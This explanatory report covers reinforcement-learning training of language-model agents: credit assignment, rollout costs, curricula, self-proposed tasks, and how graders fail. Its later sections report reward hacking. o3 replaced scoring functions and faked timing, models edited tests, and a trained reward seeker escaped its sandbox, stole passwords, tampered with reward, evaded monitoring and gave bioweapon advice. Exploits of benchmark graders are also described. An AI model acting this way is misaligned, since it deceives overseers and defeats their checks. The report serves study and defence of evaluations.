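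Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that take many searches to answer. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 33.3% correctly after ordinary GRPO and 47.0% after Self-Credit. A model with 8 billion parameters answered 27.7% and 40.6% correctly. Part of the gain came from the summaries, since a method that added summaries without changing the credit reached 36.9% with the larger model and 32.1% with the smaller one. The test set had only 83 questions, so each counted for 1.2 percentage points, though the results are averages over three runs.

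Another remedy is to bring back the critic in a form that needs less computation. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the video game Super Mario Land, in which an attempt often takes more than 100 turns. Their critic was a small image-recognition network that judged the position once per turn. The model improved much more, and more steadily, with PPO and this critic than with GRPO, though the comparison covered only one difficult stretch of one level. A small network would also find the state of a code repository much harder to judge than a game screen, which shows most of the information the critic needs.

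### Expensive rollouts

Agent tasks often need 8 or 16 rollouts each, and *Divergent Paths* (2026) identifies generating them as the main bottleneck in training.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a way to avoid most of that work. A coding agent was trained only on the opening part of each attempt, which a language model judged against a rubric. It solved 57.8% of validation tasks, 3.5 points more than an agent trained on full attempts, while using 52.7% fewer tokens. On separate test tasks, it led by 1.9 points. The paper's explanation is that the model is least certain at the start, and its early choices constrain the later ones.

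That may not hold for every kind of task. The 2026 survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* finds that stopping early saves most in long mathematical arguments, where an early mistake predicts failure, but has no established benefit for agent tasks in which a late action decides the score. For example, an agent that works well for an hour and then deletes the wrong file would look successful early on.

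New attempts can also branch from the middle of old ones. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that such a branch uses about half the resources of a full rollout. Because the branches share a beginning, differences in their final scores also help show which later steps mattered.

Developers can also save time by not waiting for the slowest attempt. Cursor generates new attempts while training continues, and can load updated weights into a model partway through an attempt. The model therefore learns partly from the actions of slightly older versions of itself, which can make training unstable. In one setting that *K2-Horizon* describes, the attempts are never more than one update out of date.

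### Partial credit and its risks

Partial credit can separate attempts that would all fail under a pass-or-fail rule. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives an example for a coding agent: 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of the tests and 1.0 for completing the task. Eight failed attempts could then have different scores for GRPO to compare. NVIDIA warns that with too many such rewards the model may learn to satisfy the checklist instead of doing the task.

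Scoring an attempt by the share of tests it passes can reward doing nothing. Consider a SWE-bench task with one test for the bug and 51 for everything that already works. An agent that changes nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests and would score 0.98. If seven attempts change nothing and the eighth tries a fix that breaks five more tests, GRPO gives the only attempt that tried to fix the bug an advantage of $-2.65$.

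*Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that giving every test equal weight misdirects training, and proposes weights that account for each test's difficulty. For programming contests, *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so getting halfway earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. Squaring would not fix the SWE-bench example, because it would only lower 0.98 to 0.96.

Scoring individual steps has had mixed results. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each step of a mathematical solution worked better than scoring only the answer. In the Super Mario experiment, Shi and colleagues also gave GRPO a reward for each turn's forward movement, but only the versions that used the final outcome improved visibly.

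Self-Credit shows that extra credit can easily go wrong. When Yin and colleagues removed the larger penalty for steps that only failed attempts cited, the smaller model learned to keep searching without settling on an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below that of ordinary GRPO, which gives no extra credit.

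## How training tasks are ordered, generated and dropped

As a model trains, it begins to pass occasionally on tasks it always failed, and to pass every time on tasks it used to pass half the time. A laboratory therefore needs a *curriculum*, a way of choosing which tasks the model practises on as it improves.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed want, as a rule of thumb, a minimum pass rate of 2–3% and tasks that vary in difficulty. One interviewee suggested a mix of pass rates such as 0%, 5% and 30%, with the 0% tasks becoming solvable after some training. Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70%, the laboratory might replace it with harder ones. A researcher added that the tasks should draw on shared skills.

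### Dropping a task at 70%

A task with a 70% pass rate gives a signal in all but about 6% of groups of eight rollouts, the same as a task with a 30% pass rate. The reason to drop it must therefore be that a harder task would make better use of the same rollouts. That is plausible, because the easier task's pass rate can rise by only 30 percentage points, compared with 70 for the harder one, and the easier task will stop being useful sooner.

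In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested whether training on harder tasks improves a model more under a fixed budget. They measured each model's pass rates on the 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K training set by running it five times on each problem. They then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, a middle tenth and a random tenth. Every copy got the same number of problems, rollouts and updates. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on the test problems.

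| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Qwen3-4B's attempts had mixed results in 34% of training steps with the hardest problems, but in less than 4% with the easiest, because the model soon passed those every time. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker at the start, had mixed results in 21% of steps with the easiest problems and gained nearly as much from them as from the hardest.

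The experiment is good evidence against practising on tasks that the model has almost mastered, but only weak evidence for a limit of 70%. Training on a random tenth of the problems, which requires no measurement, came within five points of training on the hardest tenth for every model. The hardest problems had a bigger lead over random ones, 4 to 15 points, on a second task that involves tracking objects as they change places, but each training set for that task held only about a dozen problems.

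Other developers use different limits. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently removed a mathematics problem once the model's past pass rate on it reached 90%. In a first comparison, with a model of 8 billion parameters, this raised the ceiling, meaning the pass rate that a fitted curve predicts for unlimited computing power. They then combined their best choices and took them out one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a theorem-proving model only on problems that it solved at most half the time. Since the limits in use range from 50% to 90%, the 70% figure looks more like a convention than a measured optimum.

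### Filtering by measured pass rate

A laboratory can measure pass rates once, before training, and throw out the tasks that are too easy or too hard. These measurements go out of date as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore filters the tasks at every step. Its developers call this *dynamic sampling*:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and make 16 attempts at each.
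2. Discard every task on which the attempts all passed or all failed.
3. Put the remaining tasks in a buffer, and return to step 1 until the buffer is full.
4. Update the model on the tasks in the buffer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added its improvements one at a time. The last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%. Each step took more rollouts, but the model needed fewer steps, so training took no longer. The gain might have been different without the earlier improvements.

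*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked around step 75, and that from then on the model did better without dynamic sampling. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove a task's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. The method as published can't do this, because it keeps or discards all of a task's attempts together, so the experiment may have used a different version.

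Dynamic sampling is also biased against hard tasks. With 16 attempts, a task with a pass rate of 2% gets through the filter only 28% of the time, while one with a pass rate of 70% almost always does. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this confines training to a narrow band of tasks of middling difficulty, and gives harder tasks more attempts instead. To save the compute needed to draw replacements, Khatri and colleagues leave the uninformative groups out of the update and accept a smaller batch. This also raised the performance ceiling in their first round of comparisons.

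A stricter filter keeps only the tasks from which the model has most to learn. An early example for game-playing agents, Prioritized Level Replay, returned to the levels where the agent's predictions of its own score had been furthest off. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. At each step, it draws four times as many tasks as it needs, runs the model eight times on each to estimate the pass rate $\hat p$, and trains on the quarter with the highest $\hat p(1-\hat p)$.

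The tests covered five combinations of training method and mathematics problems, using models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Final accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and the model matched the baseline's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. The smallest gain came with GRPO, perhaps because it divides by the standard deviation, but that test also used a different model and different problems.

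Fewer steps don't always make training faster, because the filter requires up to four times as many rollouts per step. In Foster and colleagues' runs with PPO, updating the weights took most of the time, so the extra rollouts lengthened each step only from 220 to 280 seconds. Training needed 2.5 times fewer steps and took about half as long. For an agent whose rollouts took up nearly all the training time, the same filter would make training take about 60% longer. For such cases, Foster and colleagues describe a variant that needs no extra rollouts.

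Filtering also can't supply new tasks. When one model approached 95% accuracy on its GSM8K training problems, Foster and colleagues had to draw eight problems for every one they needed, because so few were still useful.

### Generators with a difficulty setting

For some kinds of task, a program can produce as many new examples as the model needs, at any level of difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 such generators, each with a program that checks the answers. Settings such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word control the difficulty.

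One test of a curriculum used the task of spelling words backwards. One copy of Qwen2.5-3B started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. Another copy practised on words of all lengths from the start. The first copy learned faster and ended with better results, even on the longest words. However, this was a single simple task, and training on all lengths from the start wastes many early attempts on words the model can't yet manage.

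*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 generators that adjust the difficulty of their own problems. In each environment, training starts at level 0. The program draws problems from a range of levels and tracks the model's pass rate at the highest one. When that rate reaches 90%, the program adds a harder level, and once the range exceeds four levels, it drops the easiest. The model has then already reached 90% on three of the four levels. This method allows far more easy tasks than the 70% rule, although *RLVE* also uses dynamic sampling to discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward.

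To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to sort lists of numbers. The length of a list is roughly $3\times1.1^d$ at level $d$, so level 0 has three numbers and level 20 about 20. They compared the adjustable generator with three fixed ranges:

- With levels 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem and stopped learning.
- With levels 0 to 100, it kept learning, but slowly. This is hardly surprising, since more than half of those levels contain lists of over 130 numbers.
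- With levels 0 to 20, the same range as the test problems, it did about as well on them as with the adjustable generator, or slightly worse.

Automatic difficulty adjustment therefore offers little over a well-chosen fixed range, except that nobody has to choose the range. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than automatic adjustment for all four models they tried.

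They also applied the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Training in all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. More training on the original problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The two runs differed in their tasks as well as in how difficulty was adjusted, so we can't tell from this comparison how much either contributed.

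### Models that propose tasks

A generator covers only the kinds of task that its programmer thought of. Researchers have long tried to automate task design, at first for simulated robots and mazes. POET (2019) repeatedly altered obstacle courses for two-legged walkers and saved the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. In PAIRED (2020), an automated designer earned a reward for building mazes that one agent solved and another did not, so it gained nothing by building impossible ones.

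*Absolute Zero* (2025) brings this idea to language models. A single model acts as both a *proposer*, which writes tasks, and a *solver*, which attempts them. In its coding version the proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

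$$r=1-s\qquad\text{for } 0<s<1.$$

The proposer therefore earns most for tasks that the solver rarely passes, and gains nothing from tasks that the solver always or never passes.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tests how much this reward contributes by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps in three setups: with the *Absolute Zero* reward, with no reward for the proposer, and with a new reward. The new reward is higher when training on the proposed task would push the model's weights in a direction closer to the one from training on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

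| Proposer's reward | Coding, average accuracy | Mathematics, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in *Absolute Zero* | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement occurred even when the proposer received no reward. The difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, although the researchers ran the version without a reward only once. The new reward's lead is less certain in mathematics than in coding, because its three runs varied by more in mathematics than the 2.7 points separating it from the difficulty reward. The reference problems themselves also steered the proposer towards mathematics.

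Bailey and colleagues' system proposes theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. It starts from 3,323 theorems, and for each one the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward is $1-s$ multiplied by this score. The proposer gets no reward for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of each batch.

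After 200 rounds, Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made up to eight attempts at each theorem in every round and learned from its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison. Fitted curves predict that self-play will eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than that method, well above the 1.1% by which the fits varied. When the researchers left the proposer untrained, the solver soon ran out of useful problems.

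A proposer can learn to earn its reward without writing useful tasks. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer wrote increasingly convoluted theorems. More than 80% ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", and the conclusions grew long. These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but did little to help the solver with the original theorems.

*CompassPlay* found a different shortcut when it moved to Lean. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward measured how well a new theorem matched the proof of the old one. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. *CompassPlay* then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the old one's. With this correction, the method proved as many theorems as the difficulty reward had in 150 rounds, using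 40% less computing time, though each version was run only once.

Proposed tasks also need a basic check before the solver trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares seven combinations of rewards and checks on each of two program-prediction tasks. Without the check, training collapsed and didn't recover, whatever the rewards. Unit tests are a weak check for longer programs, so in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) the proposer writes a mathematical description of what a program must do, and software proves whether the solver's program meets it. This system improved over successive rounds and did much better than one trained on the original problems alone.

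### When order makes no difference

The simplest curriculum sorts a fixed set of tasks from easy to hard. Controlled tests have mostly found no benefit from this. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compares this order with a random one on artificial deduction problems, across several model families and with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and finds neither consistently better. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) finds that order can matter in mathematics, but that the best direction depends on the model and the task. An easy-to-hard order helped stronger models on simpler tasks, while the reverse often worked better for weaker models or harder tasks.

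Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training in stages worked less well than mixing all levels of difficulty. They built an artificial world of people, objects and family ties so that they could control everything their model had seen. They trained one version on all levels at once, another in three stages from easy to hard, and a third in six. With the same total amount of training, the mixed version did best and the six-stage version worst. The staged versions improved on harder problems but got worse elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues believe that each new stage overwrote some of what the model had learned, and that the model spent part of its training adapting to each change. Their model had only 107 million parameters, so larger ones might forget less.

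These results are compatible with the success of adjustable generators. A study of ordering uses the same tasks in every version, so the model eventually meets all of them, whereas a generator changes which tasks the model gets and can avoid those that are far too easy or too hard. The sorting experiment fits this explanation, since a well-chosen fixed range did nearly as well as automatic adjustment. A curriculum seems to help mostly by keeping tasks within the model's reach, and much less through their exact order.

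A model may also forget how to do tasks that a laboratory drops for good. Khatri and colleagues dropped tasks this way, assuming that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. This is more likely if the remaining tasks use the same skills, as they do in a large set of mathematics problems, than if training moves on to something else. The four-level range in *RLVE* offers some protection, because the model continues to practise on levels it has recently mastered. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) addresses forgetting between subjects by measuring how training on one subject changes accuracy on the others and scheduling the least disruptive subjects first.

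### From training environments to unseen ones

Training on many tasks in one environment may produce a model that performs well only in that environment. Researchers therefore distinguish new tasks in a familiar environment from new environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that new environments can differ in their states, available actions and the effects of those actions.

To test whether variety helps, Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models in separate runs on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with otherwise identical settings. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. Every model did better on these problems as the number of training environments grew. Since even one environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement must come from greater variety, not more data. However, all the environments posed self-contained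 reasoning problems, without the long exchanges that agents have with websites or databases.

More training environments also seem to help agents that use software tools. In *Agent-World*, the average score on four sets of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978, though the gains slowed after 500. About half of the average gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports steady gains for three sizes of model as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to the full 85. It describes the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

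These agent studies are less conclusive than the test with generators. Each environment comes with its own tasks, so adding environments can also add tasks. The benchmarks also test the same general activity that the models practised in training, calling software tools, and none of them measures paid work.

*SPADE* (2026), which applies self-play to generated environments, describes a growing consensus that agents will improve more from additional environments than from better algorithms. But in *Agent World Model*, training on only 10 environments severely reduced performance, probably because the model became too specialised. Performance improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

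Skills also differ in how well they transfer. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on algorithmic puzzles, and its accuracy in algebra rose from 24% to 53%. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 22 points even though the model made little progress at the games, so some of this gain may reflect a general improvement in how it works through problems. Training on the library's mathematical puzzles had uneven effects on established mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, less than the margin of error.

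In Zhu and colleagues' artificial world, some reinforcement learning made the model worse at unfamiliar problems. They tested it on combinations of length and complexity that had not appeared in this training. On three of the four kinds of reasoning, including working out what follows from a series of events, its gains were still 50–70% as large as on familiar combinations. On the fourth, working backwards from the result to a missing event, it did worse on average than before the training and improved reliably only at difficulty levels it had practised.

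## How graders fail and how models exploit them

A model learns from the grader's verdicts, which can be wrong in two ways. The grader can accept an attempt that did not accomplish the task (a *false pass*) or reject one that did (a *false fail*).

### What each kind of grader sees

Tests on code run a program on chosen inputs, so they show only what it does with those inputs. Suppose the task is to write ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, in which models write fast code for graphics chips, had a less obvious gap, because its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or its layout in memory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, re-examined a published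 set of these programs and found that the tests had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Tests do take few resources to run, though, and sometimes, as with SWE-bench, they already exist.

A check of the final state looks at what the agent left behind, such as a database record or a saved file. It doesn't show how the agent got there, and it accepts only the end states that its author foresaw. It also works badly on tasks where the agent should change nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the records are unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

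State checks also take a lot of work to write. The developers of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, reported spending twice as much effort on each task's grader as on the task itself, as Dong, Zhan and Hu note in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026).

A language model with a rubric can judge things that no test covers, such as whether a memo answers the client's question. Each verdict requires one or more calls to the model, and someone must first compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones, because accuracy varies by field. Model judges are also easy to fool. The one in WebArena accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer. An agent can also ask the judge for a good mark in its output.

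People can read the whole record of an attempt and notice problems nobody thought to check for. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that reading every record can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. People also make mistakes. The testing organisation METR reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that cheating is easy to recognise when the model describes what it is doing, but that otherwise the reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code closely.

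### How wrong verdicts distort training and scores

Suppose a laboratory trains with GRPO and makes eight attempts at each task. The table shows how a single mistaken verdict changes the advantages.

| What happened | Advantages with correct verdicts | Advantages with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All eight fail, but the grader accepts one | all 0 | accepted failure +2.65, others −0.38 |
| One succeeds, but the grader rejects it | success +2.65, failures −0.38 | all 0 |
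| Two succeed, but the grader rejects one | successes +1.73, failures −0.58 | accepted success +2.65, all others −0.38 |

In the first case, the false pass is the only training signal, so the model learns to do whatever the grader wrongly accepted. In the second, the false fail leaves a rare success unrewarded. In the third, the model learns to avoid a correct solution that the grader's author didn't expect.

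Random grading mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts, but if a trick fools the grader every time, each update makes it more common. Eventually all eight attempts at a task use it and get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so further training on that task can't remove the trick.

On a benchmark, let $q$ be the share of tasks that a system really solves. If the grader wrongly rejects a share $b$ of its successes and wrongly accepts a share $a$ of its failures, the reported score is

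$$q(1-b)+(1-q)a.$$

If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a system that solves 60% of the tasks scores 58%, and one that solves 50% scores 50%. Both scores are close to the true rates, but the gap between the systems shrinks from ten points to eight. A perfect system would score only 90%.

Grader errors do more harm when their rates differ between systems. Suppose one system solves 60% of tasks and another solves 50%. The grader passes every correct solution, but it also passes 5% of the better system's failures and 30% of the weaker one's, perhaps because the weaker system exploits a loophole. The better system then scores 62% and the weaker one 65%. Smaller differences in error rates can also matter. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the tests' errors are larger than the gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten.

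### Two audits

Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It covers whether only a system with the ability being tested can solve a task, whether the grader's result matches real success, and whether the developers disclose known weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks they checked, seven had flawed graders, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

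Experiments then measured how much the flaws affected scores. The worst flaw was in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark in which an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving anything. In WebArena, faulty text matching and an unchecked model judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. The figures for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are what an agent could gain from a flaw, which may be far more than any published score gained.

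Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks no longer worked because the live websites they used had changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the agent they tested by 28 points. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, they seem to have assumed that the agent would have solved every broken task.

Their audit found mostly false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for false fails in 150 recorded attempts that the graders of five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models from different companies reviewed the actions and screenshots from each attempt and judged whether the agent had really failed. The models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure in 74 attempts. Two groups of people then independently judged those 74 and a sample of 30 others.

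The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but was marked as failing. WebArena's grader, for instance, rejected a correct list of book recommendations. In the other seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and in another benchmark a CAPTCHA blocked a search. Five more cases remained unclear.

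WebArena's checks wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts. WorkArena's checks, which inspect fields in business records, had no detected errors in 24 attempts, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

These are shares of recorded failures, so their effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. If the overall rate of grader error applied to an agent with a score of 60%, the agent would actually have solved about 64% of the tasks. Dong, Ma and colleagues did not examine recorded successes, so any false passes could offset this increase.

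### Models that go after the grader

Many false passes are accidental, but in *reward hacking* the model gets a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment. METR saw OpenAI's o3 do this repeatedly in tests of programming and AI research. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program, but it wrote one that found the correct answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. In other attempts, o3 changed how answers were compared so that any answer counted as correct, or replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

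METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's attempts at HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every attempt. METR suggests that the scoring code, which RE-Bench let o3 read in full, may have prompted the hacking. The difference could also come from RE-Bench's tasks, which may be harder, or from the different scaffold METR used for them.

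Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. METR showed o3 a plan that o3 had written and asked ten times whether it fitted the user's intention. o3 answered no every time. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with important research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

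CAISI searched the records of its own past tests and found few cases of successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real fixes. In one, it disabled the check that had reported the bug. GPT-5 found answers to CyBench exercises on the internet three times. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI tested on CyBench guessed at an answer at least once, but no guess was correct.

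Barber and Denain's interviewees say models have improved since then. In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on coding problems that have no honest solution. The model cheated in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report. These were the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. In two other tests, Mythos Preview altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score.

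OpenAI tests whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's results, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, so a lower count could partly mean that more misconduct went undetected. This is less of a concern here if the test checks what the model does.

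### From exploiting graders to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat in training might also learn to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic researchers reported this effect in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Some of them then studied it on a large scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew to be exploitable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

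The model learned to exploit its graders during training. In simulated security tests afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, it had never carried out an unauthorised attack. This before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of exploitable graders from the effect of much more reinforcement learning.

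The model appeared well-behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. They conclude that it would do almost anything for a high score on the current task. Ordinary tests of conduct often offer no reward for misbehaving, so the problem is hard to find. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to real security incidents in 2026.

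One possible remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better once the instruction is removed. Qi and colleagues recommend it as a backup for exploits that other precautions miss. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment, which then reappears only in particular contexts. After such training, a model could pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

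### Attacking the grader before release

Researchers can search for loopholes in a benchmark before any model finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to do this. The agent studies how a benchmark computes its scores and checks for eight known types of flaw. It then writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any task, using only the information and actions available to a model under test.

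BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and exploited them to get nearly perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent's change to the code could alter the test results that the grader reads. Because BenchJack was deliberately attacking the benchmarks, its scores show how vulnerable they were but not how often models cheat when asked to do the tasks. CAISI's counts suggest that such cheating was rare on SWE-bench Verified.

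Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a fresh attack often found new ones. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that one attacker, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, found no more exploits, though a stronger model might.

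The benchmarks that patches didn't fix had a design problem, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches can't make up for missing isolation. One simple form of isolation is restoring the original files before grading. CAISI saw several models edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits didn't help them because the grader restores the original tests. o4-mini did this most often, with eight edits. CAISI now also runs its coding evaluations without internet access. Its security evaluations still let agents install software and visit approved sites, since a complete block could prevent legitimate work.

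Hidden tests make it harder to write code that merely fits the grader. CAISI suggests adding tests with different values from the ones the agent can see, which could expose programs with memorised answers, but it doesn't measure the effect. METR's contrast between HCAST and RE-Bench also suggests that hidden tests help, but doesn't prove it. Hiding the tests doesn't help if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a CyBench answer in a configuration file.

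Better checks can remove large errors. In CVE-Bench, agents attack flawed web software. One check searched the database log for a command typical of a certain attack but didn't confirm that the command had run. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Closing a shortcut inside the test network lowered the rate by another 10 points.

A stricter check may reject more correct attempts, so graders also need protection against false fails. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove it correct, an agent can submit a proof that the task itself is faulty, for example because no program can meet the specification or because the requirements contradict one another. Software checks the proof, so an agent can't excuse a failure by falsely claiming that the task is faulty. The method requires a specification in formal logic,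 which few office tasks have.

Reading the records of a model's attempts catches exploits that get past the other defences. CAISI has several language models review each attempt, then checks the suspicious cases by hand. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for. METR compared two methods on attempts by an earlier Claude model. A language-model reviewer found four cases of cheating, and a search for unusually high scores found three. Only two cases turned up in both, so each method missed some.

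Developers can combine these defences. In the benchmark in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published scientific models. A separate agent computes the scores with a standard program, on data that the working agent never sees, and an auditing agent reads every record. Some errors may still remain. *EnvOS* (2026) tested its own grading system for computer-use agents with deliberately corrupted records, and the system missed some of them. The paper concludes that such a system can be tested only within stated limits.

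When a monitor detects cheating during training, METR would rather laboratories use the finding to repair the grader than penalize the model. It warns that a penalty rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which models learned to evade the monitor. Repairing the grader takes more work, but it stops the exploit from earning a reward whether or not the monitor detects it.

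## How to tell when a test no longer separates systems

A benchmark can rank systems only while the gaps between their scores are larger than luck would produce. Suppose one agent solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (80%) and another solves 385 (77%). A leaderboard would rank the first agent higher, but that order could be due to luck even if the grader made no mistakes.

### The margin of error on a score

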